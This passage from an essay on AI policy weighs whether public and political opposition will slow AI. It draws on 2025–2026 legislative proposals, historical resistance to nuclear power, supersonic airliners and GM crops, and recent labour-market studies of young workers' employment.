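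The most far-reaching measure is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw AI far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Donald Michael considered and rejected such a moratorium in 1962, and no member of the 1964 commission proposed one.

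All four are mainly about safety and would apply to the development and release of models. A company could still use an approved model to replace as many workers as it liked. The four might slow displacement by keeping some models from being released, but that would be a side effect.

Ortutay and Sanders note that leaders of companies building the most advanced models have also called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. The makers of computers and machine tools made no similar request in the 1960s.

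President Trump has opposed a slowdown, mostly on the ground that China would gain. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. His order told them to leave alone state laws on child safety and most state laws on data centres, the two subjects on which states have been most active. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 earlier that year to drop a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, so Trump had reason to expect opposition in Congress. In early November 2026 he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But about two weeks later he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump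 warns against robust regulations* (2026).

The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which makes a strong bill more likely to reach the president. It would still need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

### Proposals for displaced workers

Politicians have said a great deal about jobs, but their proposals on jobs are less substantial than those on safety. Some of the jobs proposals resemble those debated in 1963.

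| Proposal | Form | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Require large employers to report layoffs caused by AI | Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, November 2025 | Leave alone |
| Tax companies that replace workers with machines | Report by Sanders's committee staff, October 2025 | Make the user pay |
| 32-hour week with no loss of pay | The same report | Close to "make the user pay", but charged on labour |
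| Retraining | Various | Leave alone |
| Universal basic income | Various | Leave alone, if taxpayers finance it |

The 32-hour week has the same weakness as the AFL-CIO's 35-hour week: it would make each hour of labour 25% more expensive and so encourage employers to buy machines. A high enough tax on replacing workers could offset this, but it would be hard to decide who had been replaced. A company that installs AI, loses some customers and hires fewer people the next year would have a good argument that it owed nothing.

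The Hawley and Warner bill would at least produce some figures on jobs lost to machines, which economists lacked in the 1960s. But employers would have to report the losses themselves, and the boxes they left empty on New York's form suggest they might not.

Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, doubts that a basic income would be large enough to live on and thinks the government is doing far too little to prepare. Mamo, whose job is to help Democrats answer such questions, was asked at the same event in November how politicians should respond to workers' fears. Mamo mentioned training and perhaps rules for layoffs linked to AI, admitted that such layoffs would be hard to identify, and said, "I don't think we have a robust policy response set of answers yet."

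## Whether the history shows that opposition will slow AI

By late 2026 opponents of AI had stopped or delayed many data centres, but almost no law or contract stopped employers from using AI in place of workers. Writers who look to history disagree about what comes next. Some think the opposition will fail, as it did against earlier machines, while others think it will slow AI because this case is different. A third group expects it to change the terms on which AI is adopted without much affecting the pace.

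### The argument that opposition will fail again

1. Opposition has rarely stopped a useful technology.
2. It usually failed because more people gained from the technology than lost by it, and the losers had little political influence.
3. AI is similar in both respects.
4. Opposition to AI will therefore fail.

Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* makes this case most fully. It begins with Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe near Venice who appealed to the Doge in the early 1470s to act against the printing press. The press threatened his monastery's income from copying books, but other literate Venetians wanted cheap books, and the Doge ignored him. The Luddites also lacked broad support. The British textile industry employed as many as a million people, but never more than a few thousand were active Luddites, and most of the public stood to gain from cheaper cloth.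 By the same reasoning, AI that does a junior lawyer's work hurts law students but lowers legal fees for nearly everyone else.

Two other commentaries use history to reassure readers. Pethokoukis (2026), in *The 1960s Automation Freak-Out*, points out that fear of automation has again spiked at a time of low unemployment. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, argues that technology has made lives better. If they are right, opposition may fade because the feared harm never happens. But voters can restrict a technology over a harm that never happens, so an optimistic forecast about jobs doesn't settle whether opposition will slow AI.

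There is some evidence that AI's winners outnumber its losers so far. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in summer 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 9 percent credited AI with a promotion or other advancement, and 6 percent said they had found a kind of job that did not exist before. But 3 percent of the sample is only about 38 people, and a survey of workers may miss those who lost a job and never found another.

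The weakest part of the argument is how it defines failure. Transformer observes that very few groups of workers have blocked a technology entirely in the long run. The New York printers failed by that standard, although they delayed automatic typesetting for about 11 years. A delay that long would matter a great deal to a 55-year-old accountant, or to a government that needed time to prepare.

### Technologies that opponents did hold back

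People who list opposed technologies from memory tend to remember the ones that survived. If campaigners had fought 20 inventions and stopped eight, someone who looked only at inventions in use today would find the other 12 and might conclude that opposition never works. Opposition partly or completely succeeded against nuclear power, the American supersonic airliner and European genetically modified (GM) crops, and jobs were not the main reason for opposing any of them.

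Opponents of nuclear power mostly worked through reviews and permits. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that regulators had to examine each plant's environmental effects in full. In 1976 California banned new plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste. After the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, regulators stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and demanded expensive changes to plants. On Long Island, Suffolk County refused in 1983 to take part in an evacuation plan for the new Shoreham plant. In 1989 the plant's owner, which had spent about $6 billion on it, agreed to close it before it had run commercially.

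American utilities ordered no new reactors for about 30 years after 1978, and they cancelled every one they had ordered after 1973. Opposition was only part of the reason, because demand for electricity grew more slowly after 1973 and high interest rates made any large plant expensive. But longer reviews and new rules made a doubtful investment worse. Most plants already operating kept running, and nuclear power still supplies nearly a fifth of the country's electricity.

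The supersonic airliner programme, which President Kennedy announced in June 1963, needed money from Congress because the federal government paid most of the development costs of Boeing's design. Opponents objected to sonic booms, airport noise, possible damage to the upper atmosphere and the expense. On 24 March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 against further funding, which ended the project. In 1973 the aviation regulator also banned civil supersonic flight over land, a rule that President Trump ordered it to repeal in June 2025. The AFL-CIO had wanted the aircraft because building it would create jobs. Congress stopped the project despite this support, though a few years earlier it had not restricted the machines that unions feared.

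European governments held back GM crops by withholding approval. They approved no new ones from late 1998 until May 2004, and in June 1999 five governments said they would block approvals until the European Union had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay broke trade rules. Approvals had resumed by then, mainly for imports. A 2015 law let each country ban the cultivation of approved crops, and more than half the member states did so for all or part of their territory. European farmers still grow only one GM crop commercially, a type of maize planted mostly in Spain. But European livestock eat large amounts of imported GM soya, so opposition limited the growing of GM crops in Europe much more than their use.

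Lists of successful restraint have the opposite bias. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* collects cases in which somebody had a large incentive to pursue a technology and did not. One is geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate, which the list estimates would be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, which infect volunteers on purpose to test treatments or vaccines. These cases show that restraint is possible but not how common it is, because the researchers were looking for examples of it.

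The claim that opposition rarely stops a technology is therefore much stronger for labour-saving machines than for technology in general. Opponents of reactors, supersonic airliners and GM crops were worried about safety, the environment or cost, and each technology needed a permit, an approval or public money. Current opposition to data centres looks more like opposition to those technologies than like the automation scare. The New Republic reports a May 2026 Gallup survey in which 71 percent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their communities. Opposition to local nuclear plants peaked at 63 percent in Gallup's surveys.

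### The argument that AI will meet stronger resistance

1. AI will take work from many people, including professionals with political influence.
2. They will blame AI and demand limits on it.
3. AI depends on a few companies and on very large buildings, which governments can restrict.
4. Opposition will therefore slow AI.

The economist Edoardo Campanella made an early version of this argument in 2023. *Managing the AI Backlash* compares today's associations of lawyers, doctors and architects with medieval craft guilds, which persuaded local rulers to ban machines that replaced their members. Campanella thinks well-organised lobbies could delay or derail AI in many sectors. His claim that scribes' guilds kept the printing press from wide use until the eighteenth century is weak, because printers were at work in more than 200 European towns by 1500. His point about professional rules is better,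 since a law that requires a doctor to approve every diagnosis limits AI even if nobody strikes.

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, argues that Americans are anxious about AI but that the real backlash has not begun. It predicts a backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public blames AI. Voters would then demand bans on AI in particular sectors and a right for workers to refuse automation. The essay calls this threshold arbitrary but bases it on a rule of thumb that each extra point of unemployment costs the president's party about one point of the vote. Two points would have been enough to defeat Trump in 2024. The essay adds that the anger would spread well beyond people who had lost jobs, because voters judge the economy partly by how their neighbours and others like them are doing.

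The United States passed this threshold once before. Unemployment rose by three points between August 1957 and May 1961, and many people blamed automation, but Congress responded with retraining and a tax credit for buying machines. A defender of the prediction could reasonably reply that people in 1961 had a recession to blame as well, and that AI would be harder to excuse if jobs disappeared while output grew quickly. But the country has never had mass displacement during a boom, so the history doesn't show how voters would respond.

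Physical limits also complicate the argument, because they can slow AI whatever the public thinks. Clark and Halsey (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, consider old power grids and slow connections a far greater risk to construction than local opposition. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) supports taking opposition seriously. It reports that developers cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance, and that Morgan Stanley analysts called public pushback an emerging "binding constraint".

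Dressel (2026) writes that four technology companies were on track to spend $650 billion on data centres and other infrastructure during the year. The $130 billion of projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the first quarter equals a fifth of that. But opposition probably reduced the year's construction by much less, because each project takes several years to build.

### How AI differs from the automation of 1960

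| | Automation around 1960 | AI in 2026 | Likely effect on limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers most exposed | Factory, farm and clerical workers | Programmers, customer service staff and many professionals | Stronger |
| Union membership | About 30 percent of nonfarm employees | About 10 percent of employees | Weaker |
| Makers | Many machine builders, though IBM made most computers | A few developers of the most advanced models | Stronger |
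| Facilities | Mostly inside existing factories and offices | Large new data centres | Stronger for new sites |
| Movement across borders | Owners had to ship and install machines | Users can reach software over a network | Weaker |
| Main rival | Soviet Union | China | Weaker, as before |

The workers most exposed to AI do differ from those threatened by earlier automation. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) found that workers in the most exposed occupations were more likely to be older, female, better educated and better paid. Transformer's article concedes that such people have far more influence on politics and the media than the Luddites had. A reader's reply to the article argues that AI replaces the thinking that skilled work depends on, so displaced professionals may have no comparable work to move into.

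However, professionals exposed to AI do not all have the same interests. Campanella expects law firm partners to welcome software that does their young associates' work, as long as the partners keep the valuable tasks. If so, the people with the most influence may gain from AI while people with little influence lose. Something similar happened on the West Coast docks, where older registered men gave up work rules for money and younger men without a vote did much of the heavier work that followed.

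As union membership falls, workers lose the means they most often used to delay machines in the past. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* attributes slow wage growth to policies that weakened workers' bargaining power, including through the decline of unions, and very little of it to technology. On that view, stronger unions would help workers more than limits on AI would. Professional associations could partly replace unions, but most office workers belong to neither.

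A government can inspect a few developers much more easily than thousands of users. It can also refuse a building permit, though a refusal in one town may only move the building to another. A trained model is harder to control because customers can use it from another country, and anyone can copy it if the developer has published it. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulation prevents innovation much more easily than it prevents existing technology from spreading. Political limits may therefore do more to delay future AI systems than to keep employers from using the ones they already have.

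Politicians object to limits on AI most often by citing rivalry with China, but similar arguments are decades old. Donald Michael rejected a moratorium in 1962 partly because of competition with the Soviet Union. Many people now dismiss restraint on advanced AI because military and economic competition creates such strong incentives to build it, according to an essay on Verfassungsblog. Yet Congress cancelled the American supersonic airliner even though the Soviet Union had flown one in December 1968 and Britain and France had flown Concorde two months later. AI has much greater military value than an airliner, so this example shows only that foreign competition does not rule out a limit.

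### What has happened to employment

American unemployment was 4.2 percent in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026), so voters have no general jobs crisis to blame on AI. The best evidence of harm concerns people starting their careers.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied the payroll records of between 3.5 million and 5 million employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. The records came from firms that used the payroll company ADP. The researchers, who work at Stanford University, sorted occupations into five groups according to how much of the work a language model could help with. They then compared employment in June 2026 with November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed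 groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young people in exposed jobs was therefore below where it would have been if it had kept pace by:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19 percent

The same calculation gave 15 percent with data to July 2025, so the gap has grown. Older workers had no comparable gap. Total employment in the ADP sample rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed group of occupations. Firms mostly adjusted by hiring fewer young people, and base pay changed little.

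Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they allow for education, part of it began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. In a summary of the revised study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they add that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring now depend more on their choice of method. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks rather than to assist with them. AI is probably part of the explanation, but nobody has a reliable figure for how large a part.

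Danish evidence points the other way. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared people who used chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after the chatbots arrived. They ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

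This is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms adopt chatbots and then stop hiring graduates. It doesn't rule out every effect, because firms that haven't adopted AI may also hire cautiously if they expect to adopt it soon. The employment records also end in December 2024, before AI systems could do long tasks by themselves.

*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries to compare foreign branches of companies that had adopted AI with similar branches of other companies. Junior employees became a smaller share of the workforce at the adopters, mainly because those firms added senior staff. If a firm with 50 junior and 50 senior employees hires 25 more seniors, the junior share falls from 50 to 40 percent even though no junior has lost a job.

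Research on unemployment helps explain why workers might not notice a common cause:

- Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Workers there were not losing jobs faster than before, but they were taking longer to find new ones.
- Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, divided up the fall since mid-2023 in the rate at which people leave unemployment. Workers with strong ties to the labour force in exposed occupations accounted for at most about a third of it, and workers in less exposed occupations for roughly half.
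- Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's household survey to look at graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. Their unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, even after counting those who wanted a job but were not searching.

The Budget Lab at Yale took a broader approach, tracking the mix of occupations for 33 months after ChatGPT's release and looking for workers leaving the jobs most at risk. It found stability, its researchers write in an article for Brookings, a think tank. An update on 14 October 2026 still found no clear effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

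The largest estimate of missing white-collar jobs appeared in November. The Burning Glass Institute and a group called RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer of these jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree may explain some of the shortfall.

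Even if AI caused the entire shortfall and everyone affected was unemployed, 1.5 million people would be about 0.9 percent of a labour force of roughly 170 million. That is less than half the two-point rise in unemployment that *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* treats as the trigger for a backlash. The people affected are also poorly placed to start one, because many are young and they have no shared employer or union.

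### Eleven years of study and three years of ChatGPT

The speed of AI deployment is one reason to expect a different outcome this time. Congress held its first automation hearings in October 1955, and the national commission reported ten years and four months later, in February 1966. If a similar inquiry had begun when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and taken as long, it would report in the spring of 2033.

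ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023. OpenAI, the company that makes it, announced in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* on 29 September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in all. That is a twelvefold increase in about 35 months. Twelvefold growth is about 3.6 doublings, so the number of users doubled every:

35 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 10 months

Growth has since slowed. Tech.eu reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. Until then the number had doubled about every eight months, but at the following year's pace doubling would take about 20 months. The comparison is approximate because the 2026 figure covers all of OpenAI's users, while the earlier ones cover only ChatGPT's.

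The two intervals also measure different things, the length of a political debate and the time a product took to spread. Governments can act faster when they feel urgency. Congress passed the retraining act ten months after Kennedy asked for it, and New York's governor paused permits for large data centres within six weeks of the legislature's vote. But a slow inquiry did little harm in the 1960s, because most firms took years to adopt new machines anyway. AI would already be in wide use before a ten-year inquiry finished.

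We can learn almost nothing about job loss from user numbers. A teacher who asks ChatGPT for a recipe counts as one weekly user, and so does an accountant who uses it all day. A company might replace 50 clerks with AI built into its own software without adding any users to the total. Use can also spread without reducing work. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, 85 percent of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other work tasks, which fits the finding that their recorded hours did not change.

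The figures are better evidence about politics, because a voter who uses AI every week has something to lose from a strict limit. Still, many regular users also tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast.

### The argument that opposition will change AI's terms

1. In earlier disputes, governments and unions more often changed who paid for a machine, or the conditions of its use, than kept it out.
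2. Many people now want protection from AI, while users, companies and military planners want the technology to keep advancing.
3. Politicians can offer protection through rules, charges and compensation without stopping AI.
4. Opposition will therefore shape AI more than it slows it.

*The Coming AI Backlash*, by McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, comes closest to this position. McGuire expects AI to be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, with job losses forcing politicians to act. He considers both near-zero federal regulation and a "draconian pause" politically unsustainable. He wants the government to test models before release, support displaced workers, share the gains through taxes and keep American technology from China. A Brookings article on the coming backlash describes a common cycle in which people welcome a new technology, its problems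 accumulate and the public demands oversight. Cars followed this cycle. Congress passed the first comprehensive federal car safety law in 1966, when most families already owned a car. The law made cars safer, and they remained common.

Nuclear power is the main counterexample, because the conditions placed on it did slow deployment. Nobody banned reactors nationally. Each review, design change and evacuation plan had its own justification, but together they made new plants so slow and expensive to build that utilities stopped ordering them. A series of modest conditions on AI could have the same effect.

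Whether political limits would slow AI depends partly on how the delay accumulates. Suppose every new model must pass a six-month review. McGuire cites two studies that found the capabilities of leading models doubling about every four months. At that rate, the best model awaiting release would be one and a half doublings ahead of the best one on the market, or about 2.8 times as capable. But the public would get each improvement just six months late, and progress would continue at the same speed. The review would slow progress only if it took longer each time, or if its cost discouraged companies from building the next model. Both problems affected nuclear reactors, as construction times kept growing and utilities had to pay interest on unfinished plants.

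A different objection is that opposition may neither slow the adoption of AI at work nor change the terms on which employers adopt it. Most people in jobs exposed to AI lack the bargaining power that dockers and printers had, and recent laws barely address the replacement of workers.

Defenders of the argument can argue that help for displaced workers would also shape how firms deploy AI, but whether it would depends on who pays. Irwin and Brown describe a proposal by Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, who would rather maintain full employment than send cash to people without work. He wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, much the same jobs that the 1966 commission recommended. Funding the plan through a charge on each use of AI in place of a worker would change a firm's reasons to deploy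 it, whereas funding it through general taxes on a richer economy would leave deployment much the same.
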